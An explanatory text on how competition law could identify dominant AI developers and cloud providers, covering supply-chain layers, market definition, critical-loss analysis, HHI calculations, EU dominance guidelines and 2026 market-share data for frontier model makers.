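# Identifying dominant AI developers and compute providers by their market power

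## What does it mean to reach a company through its market power?

An electricity distributor with an exclusive franchise from the state is easy for a regulator to identify. The franchise names the company, the territory it alone may serve, and usually its duties, such as connecting every household and charging only prices the regulator approves. Nobody has to prove that the company is powerful. By contrast, no exclusive right to develop AI models is held by OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google (Gemini), or to rent out computers by Amazon or Microsoft, the two largest sellers of cloud computing. Anyone with enough money and engineers may enter either business.

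A company has formal exclusive status when the state gives it, and denies to others, the right to be the only supplier or one of a few. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2006/111/EC* (2006), which deals with the finances of publicly owned and privileged companies, defines two such rights in European Union law. An exclusive right is one that a member state grants to a single company to provide a service or carry on an activity within a given area. A special right goes to a limited number of companies that the state has chosen by something other than "objective, proportional and non-discriminatory criteria". A licence that any applicant can get by meeting fair, published conditions is therefore not a special right, so a government that began to license AI models would not necessarily be granting exclusive status.

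The EU's procurement rules for utilities use a different wording. According to a European Commission note on those rules, a special or exclusive right arises from an official grant whose effect is to limit an activity to one or more entities. Under both wordings, the right comes from an act of the state. A company left alone in a market because its competitors went bankrupt has no exclusive right in this sense, however much its customers depend on it.

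To reach that company, the law needs a functional test, which looks at a company's actual position and effects and ignores its titles. Most functional tests depend on market power, the ability to raise prices, lower quality or impose terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A café with a competitor next door lacks this power, because it would lose its customers if it doubled its prices. EU and British lawyers call market power dominance when it is strong enough for a company to act largely independently of its rivals and customers. The American term is monopoly power.

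### Who supplies whom

A company can hold market power at any point along the chain of businesses that produces an AI service. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman divides that chain into four layers. The first is hardware. Nvidia leads in designing the specialised chips that AI runs on, the Taiwanese company TSMC leads in manufacturing them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The second is cloud infrastructure, the data centres full of these chips where customers rent computing capacity. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead this layer.

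The third layer is models. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta trains a model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of chips, and then needs more chips to run the model whenever someone uses it. The fourth layer is applications, the products people use, such as chatbots and coding assistants.

Economists call the layers nearer the basic inputs upstream and those nearer the final customer downstream, so chips are upstream of cloud services, which are upstream of models. The division into four layers is a convenience. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats data as a fifth segment. *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, by the competition scholars Stucke and Ezrachi, places data companies at the upstream end with the chip makers and cloud providers.

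Stucke and Ezrachi also describe a competitive version of this chain, with several rivals in each layer and no company active in more than one. The second condition is strict, since many ordinary firms make their own inputs to save money, but the comparison still gives some idea of how far AI is from a textbook competitive market. Google is active in all four layers. It designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and has started selling them to other data-centre operators. It also rents out cloud capacity, trains the Gemini models and builds them into products that it sells to the public.

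Companies that stay mainly in one layer have complicated ties to the others. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Google is all of these at once:

- As a supplier, it rents Anthropic computing capacity, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion on it through 2033.
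- As an investor, it owned 13.7 per cent of Anthropic after the November listing, by the figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.
- As a distributor, it sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest.
- As a rival, it sells Gemini.

Amazon is in a similar position. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with it through 2036, and Amazon holds a 14.7 per cent stake in Anthropic. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC were among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*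 (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which trains competing models.

Ties like these give a supplier two conflicting incentives. Google could favour Gemini over Claude in its own cloud, and Anthropic warned investors about that risk and about the providers' ability to see its prices and commercial terms. In the extreme case, which competition lawyers call foreclosure, a supplier shuts out a rival by denying or degrading something the rival needs. But Google also collects rent, fees and share gains when Anthropic does well, so it has reason to keep Anthropic healthy. An ownership chart doesn't show which incentive is stronger. It may even mislead, because Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), belongs mainly to "strategic business partners" and has no voting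 rights except where the law requires them. Under a test based on votes, the two companies would have no control of Anthropic, although they own more than a quarter of it, supply much of its computing power and handle a large part of its sales.

### Markets, shares and the HHI

To measure a company's market power, one must first define the market. The relevant market is the set of products and places that customers treat as real substitutes. If customers could easily move from AWS to Azure when AWS raised its prices, the two belong in the same market. If a customer needs a data centre in Europe for legal reasons, a cheaper one in Texas may not be a substitute.

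Small changes in how a market is defined can change companies' measured shares. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) covers rented computers, rented software platforms and private systems that a provider hosts for a single client. By that definition, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 28, 20 and 15 per cent of worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or 63 per cent together. In public cloud alone, which excludes the hosted private systems, their combined share was 67 per cent. The two figures are easy to confuse. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gave 67 per cent as the three companies' share of all enterprise cloud spending, directly above individual shares that add up to 63.

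A larger problem with using these figures for AI is that they measure what customers spend, so they exclude the capacity Google uses to train Gemini. Meta, which runs one of the world's largest fleets of data centres mainly for itself, is missing from the published ranking. AI-specific services make up only about a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so a company could lead the whole cloud market and trail in the part an AI developer cares about, or the reverse.

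Market shares also overstate power where customers multi-home, or use several competing suppliers at once. A customer that already runs on two clouds can shift work from one to the other when terms get worse. This protects the customer only as far as it can actually switch. Anthropic buys capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, but it owes minimum payments to the first three whether or not it uses the capacity, and it told investors that moving its workloads would be "costly, time-consuming".

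To sum up a whole market in one number, competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in the market, with shares in percentage points:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 30 per cent adds 900 points, while three firms with 10 per cent each add 300 in total. The example in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) has four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for a score of 2,600. American agencies generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

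For cloud services, Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* put the three leaders at 28, 21 and 14 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Their contribution is

28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421.

The other 37 per cent of the market adds little to the index because it is split among small firms, whose shares add little when squared. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, using Synergy's data, that the leaders held 26, 19 and 16 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which lowered the sum of their squared shares to 1,293. Including every smaller provider in that ranking brings the total to about 1,360. So the worldwide cloud market is moderately concentrated, well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration, though it is often called an oligopoly.

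That result deserves some caution because it depends on the market definition. In public cloud alone, the index would be higher. If each leader's share rose in proportion from the 63 per cent total to the 67 per cent total, their second-quarter contribution would go from 1,409 to about 1,590 points. The index also describes a whole market and cannot single out a company in it. The American agencies mostly use it to review mergers, and a high index does not trigger such a review without a merger. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they calculate shares within a relevant market and assess whether the merger creates or adds to high concentration. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power.

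### After the event or in advance

Competition law uses market power in two ways. The older one applies after a company has acted. Dominance itself is lawful, since a company may have won its customers with a better product. The law forbids abusing it, for example by cutting off a rival that depends on the company, or by making customers take a second product to get the first. The authority can fine the company or order it to stop only after defining the market, showing that the company is dominant in it and that particular conduct was abusive, and addressing the company's justifications. In the United States the offence is monopolisation, and the agencies usually have to prove it in court.

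Stucke and Ezrachi think this approach has done badly in digital markets. Cases took years, penalties were often just fines, and Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft kept their positions. Many competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that tip a digital market towards one or two winners. They conclude that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

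The newer way sets duties in advance. A legislature defines the kind of position that brings a company under the law and the duties that follow. The regulator then designates the companies that hold such a position, and from then on each must obey the duties whether or not it has ever abused that position. The EU's Digital Markets Act and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 both work this way. Much like the electricity franchise, designation gives the regulator a named company with known obligations, but the state grants the company nothing.

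Duties imposed in advance can fall on a company that has done no harm, or on one that was about to lose its lead anyway. The OECD warns that early action may hold back innovation, while late action lets concentration become entrenched until remedies are difficult to carry out. It recommends close monitoring, which is sensible but leaves open when a regulator should act.

### What a good test has to do

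Size is a poor guide to which AI companies a test should pick out. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, yet its share of the cloud market in the third quarter of that year was 2 per cent. It might have a great deal of power over customers of its models and almost none over buyers of computing capacity, and a test has to distinguish these two kinds of power.

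Reaching a company through its market power also has to be fast enough to keep up with the market. SpaceX began selling cloud services only in 2026 and was sixth in the world by the third quarter of that year. The cloud market doubled in two years. A three-year investigation would end with a decision about a market that had since changed greatly, although a position that survived three years of such growth would be strong evidence of lasting power.

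Finally, a test should lead to duties that are worth imposing. Sitaraman proposes borrowing from the American law of networks, platforms and utilities, which also underlies electricity franchises. The duties he proposes include equal access for all customers, rules that let customers switch easily between providers, and legal separation between the layers, so that a cloud company could not also own models. Equal access makes obvious sense for a company that rents computers to its competitors. It is harder to say what this duty would add for a developer like OpenAI, unless other businesses have come to depend on its models and cannot replace them with a rival's.

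## How would an authority prove that an AI company is dominant?

Suppose the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, suspects that an AI developer is using its strength to shut out rivals. The Commission would define the market using its notice on market definition, adopted in February 2024 to replace a 1997 notice. To show that the developer is dominant in that market, it would use its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), which cover dominance and conduct that excludes rivals. Article 102 is the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position.

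According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission published draft guidelines in August 2024, adopted the final guidelines on 3 September 2026 and then withdrew its 2009 enforcement guidance. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission can depart from them in a particular case if it gives reasons.

### Drawing the market

Authorities usually define a market with a thought experiment called the hypothetical monopolist test. The authority imagines that a single company sold every product in a group, and considers whether that company would profit from a lasting price rise of 5 to 10 per cent. If it would, customers have no good enough substitute outside the group, and the group is a relevant market. If too many customers would leave, the authority adds the product they would switch to and repeats the test.

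How many is too many depends on the size of the price rise, X, and on the seller's margin, M, both as percentages of the original price. The margin is what the seller keeps from a sale after paying the cost of serving it. Following the rise, the seller earns X more on every sale it keeps and forgoes M on every sale it loses. If L is the fraction of sales lost, the seller breaks even when

X × (1 − L) = M × L, which gives L = X / (X + M).

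Economists call this break-even figure the critical loss. Suppose a developer sells access to its model through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model. It charges $10 per unit and spends $4 to serve each one, so its margin is 60 per cent. For a 5 per cent price rise, the critical loss is 5 / (5 + 60), or 7.7 per cent. Before the rise, the developer earns $6,000 on 1,000 sales. At $10.50 it earns $6.50 per sale, so it needs about 923 sales to earn the same amount. If it would lose more than about 77 of every 1,000 sales, the rise is unprofitable and the market is wider than the authority first assumed.

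The formula only gives the threshold, and the authority still has to estimate how many customers would actually leave. *Recent Observations About Critical Loss Analysis*, by the consultant economist Harris, describes an American case from 1999 with nearly the same numbers. The government tried to block a merger of the only two hospitals in Poplar Bluff, a small city in Missouri. The hospitals' margins of 58 to 66 per cent implied a critical loss of 7 to 8 per cent for a 5 per cent price rise. Records of where patients lived and which hospitals they used indicated that far more than 8 per cent had alternatives further away. The appeals court decided that the government had defined the market too narrowly and ruled for the hospitals.

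This argument helps a company under investigation. The higher its margin, the fewer customers it has to lose for a price rise to be unprofitable, so the wider the market looks and the smaller the company's share of it. *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust Analysis*, by the US Justice Department economist Pittman, gives the standard reply, from the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro. A company can sustain a high margin only if its customers don't react much to price, so it would probably lose few of them by raising its price.

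In the API example, the textbook model of pricing implies that a company that chooses a 60 per cent margin would lose about 8.3 per cent of its sales if it alone raised its price by 5 per cent. Some of those customers would go to rivals inside the candidate market, and the hypothetical monopolist would keep their business because it owns those rivals too. If only 8 in every 100 departing customers did so, the monopolist's loss would fall just below the break-even level of 7.7 per cent, and the price rise would be profitable.

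Harris disputes that a high margin implies loyal customers. He points out that take-out restaurants compete fiercely despite margins of roughly 80 per cent on this measure. Their margins are high because rent and equipment cost the same however many meals they sell. AI developers seem similar, since training a model costs the same however many people use it, and the margin on each sale has to pay for it. A high margin on API sales is therefore weak evidence either way, and an authority would do better to look for evidence of customers switching.

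Dominance cases are also prone to an error called the cellophane fallacy. In 1956 the US Supreme Court found that du Pont's cellophane competed with other wrapping materials, since customers would switch if its price rose. But a monopolist raises its price until customers start to switch, so testing a further rise from the monopoly price makes the market look wider than it is. The Commission may therefore start from the price that would prevail under effective competition, or rely on other evidence. AI models have never been sold in a settled market, so estimating their competitive price would be largely guesswork.

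### Why AI strains the test

Many people use chatbots for free, so an authority can't test whether they would leave after a 5 per cent price rise. For free products, the Commission can instead ask about a small but lasting fall in quality. It did so in its Google Android case, where it considered whether users and phone makers would abandon Android's app stores if these became slightly worse. The EU's General Court accepted this in 2022 and did not require the Commission to quantify the decline. A chatbot provider could make its free service worse by, for example, lowering the daily message limit or answering with a smaller model. An authority could reasonably ask how many users would then leave, but it would be hard to say which cut in the limit corresponds to a 5 per cent price rise.

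Companies may sell paid products at or below cost while they pursue growth. Charles River Associates' *Market Definition in Industries with Dynamic Demand* (2021), a consultancy paper, notes that low or negative margins can result either from fierce competition or from companies in a young industry investing in future customers. The critical loss formula cannot distinguish the two. At a margin of zero it gives a critical loss of 5 / (5 + 0), or 100 per cent, so a monopolist would gain from a 5 per cent price rise even if it kept only one customer. Taken literally, this result would make every loss-making chatbot a separate market.

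A seller can use its market power to overcharge even while its prices fall. If competition would have cut the price of a given quality of model from $10 to $5 over a year, but a powerful seller cut it only to $7, its customers pay 40 per cent more than they would have under competition. Developers also bill by the token, a short chunk of text, and a new model may use more or fewer tokens for the same job, so the price of a finished task can change a lot while the listed price stays the same. New models arrive every few weeks, so customers who switch may be reacting to quality rather than price, and the Commission gives less weight to switching that is unrelated to a change in the terms on offer.

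Lawyers, programmers and teenagers doing homework may also all use the same model, and whether they belong to one market depends partly on whether the developer can charge them different prices. The Commission will usually treat a group of customers as a separate market if the seller can recognise its members, if they can't avoid a higher price by buying through someone else, and if the difference in treatment lasts. A developer can easily recognise programmers who buy its coding assistant, but it would have more trouble stopping them from buying general access and using that to write code.

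A market can also be wider if suppliers can easily switch between products. The Commission once put various grades of stainless steel in one market because mills could switch between them quickly and cheaply, although a buyer who needed one grade couldn't use another. It has defined cheese markets more narrowly because a mozzarella maker cannot start producing ricotta at short notice without significant cost. Developers of general models could similarly argue that they belong in one market because each of them can serve any use. That's plausible for answering questions, but a good coding assistant takes specialised training and has to work with the customer's other software, so cheese is the closer comparison.

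The Commission can still investigate, because it does not have to run the test with real numbers. In most cases it uses the test only to interpret other evidence, such as companies' internal documents, records of which rival won a lost customer, and buyers' answers to questionnaires. A model's outage could also show where customers go when they cannot use their usual supplier. But the Commission cautions that customers may react differently to a product's disappearance than to a modest change in its terms.

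### What a market share proves

Once the authority has defined a market, it can calculate shares. The American benchmark comes from *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), or *Alcoa*. Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 per cent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and that 33 per cent was certainly not enough. Alcoa's own share was about 90 per cent if the court counted everything it produced and ignored recycled metal, 64 per cent if the court included recycled metal, and 33 per cent if it also left out the aluminium that Alcoa used in its own factories. Hand used the 90 per cent figure. Later American courts have rarely found monopoly power below half the market, and even a proven monopolist breaks American law only if it has also acted anticompetitively.

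EU law sets a lower threshold. In *AKZO* (1991), which concerned a Dutch chemicals company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a 50 per cent market share is in itself evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines keep that rule for companies that hold such a share for a sustained period, whose length depends on the market. A company below 50 per cent can still be dominant. The court found United Brands, a banana importer, dominant with between 40 and 45 per cent, partly because its rivals were much smaller. Below 40 per cent, the European Commission considers dominance "generally unlikely".

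That last threshold matters to AI companies and was contentious. The law firm Freshfields welcomed it as a retreat from the draft, which had suggested that even a company with a very low market share might be dominant, but thinks the Commission still intends to make intervention easier. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the final text takes a middle course and does not return to the more economic approach of the old guidance.

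The Commission also allowed itself two exceptions below 40 per cent, for cases where customers depend on the company or its rivals are short of capacity. The second could well arise in AI. If a developer's competitors have no spare computing power, its customers can't move to them in large numbers, however good the rival models are.

In fast-growing markets with short product cycles, the Commission accepts that a high share may be a poor guide to dominance because it may not last. The General Court took this view of consumer video calls in 2013, when it upheld the approval of Microsoft's purchase of Skype. A high share that stays stable may still be reliable evidence in such a market, as the court found for French broadband in 2007. An AI authority would therefore want shares over several periods. The Commission usually measures shares over a year and collects at least three years of data.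 When the guidelines came out, three years of data on chatbots would have gone back to ChatGPT's first year.

The measure the authority uses matters as much as the period. The Commission normally counts sales to outside customers, so it would probably have left out the aluminium that Alcoa used itself, just as the cloud rankings leave out Google's own use of its chips. It can instead use capacity where capacity is strategically important, research spending where companies compete through research, or the number of users where the product is free. Each measure would produce a different ranking of AI companies.

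### One set of sales, several verdicts

An authority could plausibly define the market for AI models in at least five ways. It could include all language models or only those at the frontier. It could also define the market by product, as consumer chatbots, coding assistants, or API access for businesses.

Suppose three frontier developers, A, B and C, compete with many smaller companies whose models are somewhat behind. For simplicity, assume that chatbots, coding assistants and API access bring in equal revenue and that A, B and C sell only frontier models. The percentages below are invented, but all are calculated from the same set of sales.

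| Market definition | A | B | C | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All language models | 35 | 31 | 15 | 19 |
| Frontier models only | 43 | 39 | 18 | none |
| Consumer chatbots | 60 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Coding assistants | 20 | 55 | 10 | 15 |
| Enterprise access by API | 25 | 35 | 15 | 25 |

If the market includes all language models, no company reaches 40 per cent and the case would probably end there. If it includes only frontier models, A is in the range where the Commission would need further evidence, and B is just below it. A meets the *AKZO* presumption of dominance in chatbots, and B meets it in coding assistants. In the United States, A's 60 per cent of chatbots would be in the range that Hand doubted was enough for a monopoly. The Commission may leave a market undefined when its conclusion would be the same on every plausible definition, but here it would have to choose a definition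 because the conclusions differ.

The choice between the two broad definitions depends on whether enough customers would accept a slightly older model to avoid a 5 per cent price rise. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the frontier is only part of the market for advanced AI. They count three, perhaps three and a half, companies at the frontier, followed by many others whose models would have been the best in the world about six months earlier. Many of those older-generation models are free to use. This is good evidence that alternatives exist, but it doesn't show whether enough customers would switch to them. Customers who use a model to draft emails probably would, but those for whom a small gain in reliability saves hours of checking may find a 5 per cent price rise trivial.

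Competition may also run in one direction only. A cheaper frontier model could easily take customers from an older model, while the older model does little to restrain the frontier model's price. The European Commission recognises this asymmetry and defines the market starting from the product of the company under investigation, so it could place the two models in one market when it investigates the older model's maker and in separate markets when it investigates the frontier developer.

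An index calculated for the whole sector hides these choices about market boundaries. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the HHI for use of frontier models near 1,150, well below the American threshold for high concentration. Akimitsu justifies dividing the sector into layers by arguing that each is a step in building AI that a user cannot replace with another. That reasoning works for the machines that print the finest circuits, which only one company makes, but it doesn't establish whether a chatbot and a coding assistant compete. Akimitsu also cites work by Benkard and colleagues showing that the median index in narrowly defined American product markets fell between 1994 and 2019, while broader measures suggest that concentration grew over the same period.

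The authority must also define the market geographically, because some European customers cannot use servers abroad or will not use a Chinese model. When a company describes its market as global, the Commission does not take that as proof that European buyers can choose among all the world's suppliers. Under Article 102, dominance in a substantial part of the EU is enough.

### Evidence beyond the share

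A company with 60 per cent of sales has little market power if newcomers can quickly take those sales away. The authority must therefore look for barriers to entry. The Commission's guidelines specifically mention AI, where the need for large, high-quality datasets and the computing power to analyse them may keep newcomers out. They also list other barriers that apply to AI companies, including scarce talent, large financial resources and ownership of several layers of the supply chain. If most rivals own several layers, a newcomer may have to enter them all at once.

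Researchers disagree about how high these barriers are. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, which Slawson wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, points to the cost of training, then about $100 million for that model, and to network effects, in which a company with more users collects more data and builds a better model, which attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this loop has weakened because developers now improve models largely by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers, so the number of users matters less. They also argue that catching up is cheap even though leading is expensive. If they are right, an authority would have trouble proving high barriers to a market for all models, but an easier time with a market for frontier models only.

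Switching costs can protect a company even where entry is easy. A business that has built its software around one model may have to retest everything before it switches, and many consumers stay with their provider just out of habit. A newcomer can more easily win over customers who already use several providers.

A company with a modest share can be dominant over its own customers through what competition lawyers call an after-market. The standard example is a printer and its cartridges, where the printer's maker may be nearly the only source of cartridges that fit. An AI equivalent might be a developer's service for adapting its own model to a customer's data. Competition among printers protects buyers of cartridges only under four conditions, all of which must hold:

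- Buyers can compare lifetime costs when they choose a printer.
- They are likely to do so.
- Enough of them would choose another printer if cartridges became too dear.
- They would do so within a reasonable time.

AI customers would often struggle to meet the first condition, since they can't know what a developer will charge in two years for a model it hasn't built yet. An unmet condition does not by itself prove dominance, but it means the authority can no longer assume that competition among models solves the problem.

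Strong buyers are evidence against dominance. A buyer is strong if it could quickly move to another supplier, help a new one enter the market or make the product itself, or could credibly threaten to. A cloud company that distributes a developer's model and also trains its own fits this description well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may restrain Anthropic more than its rivals' prices do, given how much of its revenue passes through them. But the Commission won't rule out dominance because a few large customers can protect themselves if thousands of small ones cannot.

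Direct evidence of market power could carry more weight than indirect evidence. An authority would have such evidence if a developer raised its prices, tightened its usage limits or withdrew a popular model, and its customers stayed although rivals offered better terms. Profits are less helpful. The EU courts held in *Michelin* (1983) that a company can be dominant while losing money, so a developer cannot disprove dominance by pointing to its losses. High profits on their own also prove little, since they may be the return on a risky, expensive training run that succeeded.

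### Dominance by several companies together

Three companies lead at the frontier, so perhaps none is dominant alone but all three are dominant together. Under EU law, two or more independent companies hold a collective dominant position if, from an economic point of view, they act together on a market, and if they can ignore competitors and customers to an appreciable extent. They don't need to have agreed to act together. In a market with few sellers, each may expect the others to match any price cut, so all of them may keep prices high without communicating.

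The test for silent coordination comes from *Airtours v Commission* (2002). The Commission had blocked a merger between two British package-holiday companies that would have left three large ones. The court annulled the decision because the Commission had not shown that the three would be able to coordinate. The guidelines group the conditions for silent coordination under four headings, and AI developers would meet some of these conditions better than others.

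The companies would have to reach a common understanding of how to act. This is easiest in a stable market of similar companies, but frontier developers sell changing products and differ in size, costs and ownership of chips. Each company would also have to be able to see whether the others were complying. List prices for API access are public, but discounts to large customers are not. A company that deviated would have to expect a response that made deviating pointless. This condition is easy to meet, because rivals can cut prices within days. Finally, outsiders must be too weak to undermine the arrangement. The makers of cheap or free models just behind the frontier are a serious obstacle to meeting this condition, unless customers won't accept their models as substitutes.

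A case based on silent coordination over price therefore looks weak. The Commission notes that authorities have rarely brought cases of silent coordination under Article 102, although it expects that algorithms may make coordination easier to sustain, even in complicated markets. Coordination on something simpler, such as a contract term that every developer copies, would be easier to observe and maintain.

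Contracts and shareholdings can also lead companies to act as one, even when one supplies the other. Google and Amazon, for example, both supply Anthropic and own part of it. An authority would have to show that such links actually lead the companies to act as one. If Google only held non-voting shares in Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini, that would hardly be enough. An agreement that let Google influence Anthropic's prices or choice of customers would be much better evidence. Once an authority has shown that companies act as one, it assesses their dominance much as it would for a single company, and a combined market share above 50 per cent counts against them.

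## Do frontier model developers hold market power, now or in prospect?

An authority that relied on the most accessible public data on AI models would probably conclude that no developer is dominant. These data come from OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to hundreds of models from many companies through one API and publishes how many tokens each model handles. On 20 July 2026 about a dozen suppliers shared its traffic; the largest had 19 per cent and no other reached 16 per cent. Akimitsu's HHI of about 1,150 is based on these shares. It is a lower bound because it leaves out unnamed suppliers.

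OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, though. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts it at just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and nearly half of its tokens in late 2025 went to programming, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Its figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from developers such as Anthropic, and cover only customers who have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

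Measuring market share by tokens also overstates the position of cheap models. Chinese developers accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in July 2026, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their share of spending was probably far smaller.

The platform's data are more useful for comparing one use of AI with another. Demirer and colleagues calculated a separate concentration index for each category of use, based on queries that OpenRouter sorted by purpose during 2025. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000. The index for the whole platform was much lower because different companies led in different uses. The researchers warn that a category of use is not necessarily a market in the legal sense, and translation is a good example. It was the most concentrated category but among the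 cheapest, at about $0.17 per million input tokens. Many models can translate, so a developer that raised the price of a popular one would probably lose its customers quickly.

### What businesses spend

Surveys of business spending show a more concentrated market, but they disagree about who leads it. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's report on business use of AI, draws on a Morning Consult poll of nearly 400 American decision-makers, conducted between 8 and 26 September 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a newspaper article, gives Menlo's estimates of how businesses divide their API spending.

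Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, apparently around the start of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports the results.

Ramp, which sells company credit cards and expense software, records what its American customers pay. The newsletter Big Technology reports what share of these customers pay each developer, and *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German investor site Aktiencheck, reports how their spending is divided among developers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked businesses which platform they mainly use to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In total, 162 businesses named a platform.

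| Measure, in per cent | When | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on API access (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 55 | 31 | 9 |
| Large companies' spending on models (The Decoder) | around the turn of 2026 | not given | 56 | not given |
| Ramp customers' spending on AI use (*Anthropic Aktie*) | week to 15 November 2026 | 58.7 | 37.2 | not given |
| Ramp customers paying the developer (Big Technology) | September 2026 | 43.8 | 40.6 | not given |
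| Main platform for building agents (Marshall) | August 2026 | 11 | 33 | 24 |

Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz each found that one developer had about 55 per cent of spending, but it was Anthropic in Menlo's survey and OpenAI in Andreessen Horowitz's. Each firm invests in the developer it found to be leading, which is a reason for caution, although the surveys were months apart and Anthropic grew very quickly in between. Ramp's payment records also show Anthropic leading by late 2026, but Ramp's customers include many technology and growth companies and do not represent American business as a whole.

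By Menlo's figures, the three leaders alone contribute 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 points to the HHI, more than twice the US threshold for high concentration. A year earlier, with shares of 40, 27 and 21 per cent, they contributed 2,770. If API access for businesses is a relevant market, Anthropic's 55 per cent share is high enough for EU law to presume dominance, provided the share lasts.

That proviso is a serious obstacle. Anthropic gained 15 percentage points in a year and Google lost 12. Menlo estimates that annual business spending on deploying AI rose over the same period from $33 billion to a rate of $176.8 billion. An authority that opened a case on the September figures would have only one year above 50 per cent, in a market that had grown fivefold. Agent platforms would make the case harder still, because a business that gets its models from Anthropic may build its agents with OpenAI's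 tools, and Marshall's ranking puts Anthropic third.

The customers are unusually concentrated too. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that top group spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16 for the median firm overall. The large buyers can bargain and threaten to leave. A firm spending $16 per employee cannot, but it also has little to lose, so the customers most exposed to a developer's market power are probably those in between.

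### Consumer chatbots

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (cited in Goldstein and Salib). This is one of the largest user bases of any product, but calculating a market share also requires the number of people who use rival chatbots and how many of them also use ChatGPT. If 900 million people used one chatbot, 600 million used a rival, and 300 million of them used both, the first chatbot would reach 75 per cent of the 1,200 million people who used either. Its share would be 60 per cent if people who used both were counted twice, for a total of 1,500 million. Its share of time spent could be higher or lower than either figure.

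All these shares would meet the EU presumption, but a US court might find 75 per cent enough and 60 per cent doubtful. The OECD says that reliable data on AI market shares are hard to obtain. In consumer markets, it is more concerned about how people come to use a chatbot. A company that also controls a phone's operating system or a popular office suite can make its own chatbot the default, and many people never change a default. OpenAI's lead could therefore shrink even if no customer decided that ChatGPT was worse. An authority assessing market power over consumers would have to examine Google's control of distribution as well as OpenAI's number of users.

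### Entry and prices

The OECD calls the market for language models "highly oligopolistic" because entering it costs so much, even though the number of developers has grown. It found 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also measures the best performance a customer can buy at each price, which it calls the AI economic frontier. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8, and models typically stayed there for only a few months.

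A count of developers gives a company with ten customers the same weight as OpenAI, and it doesn't show what kind of company is entering the market. By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues had found 85 developers on OpenRouter. Of these, 75 published open models and 10 kept their models closed, meaning that customers could use them only through the developer or a company it had licensed. The number of closed developers had not changed since April, and nearly all the newcomers published open models.

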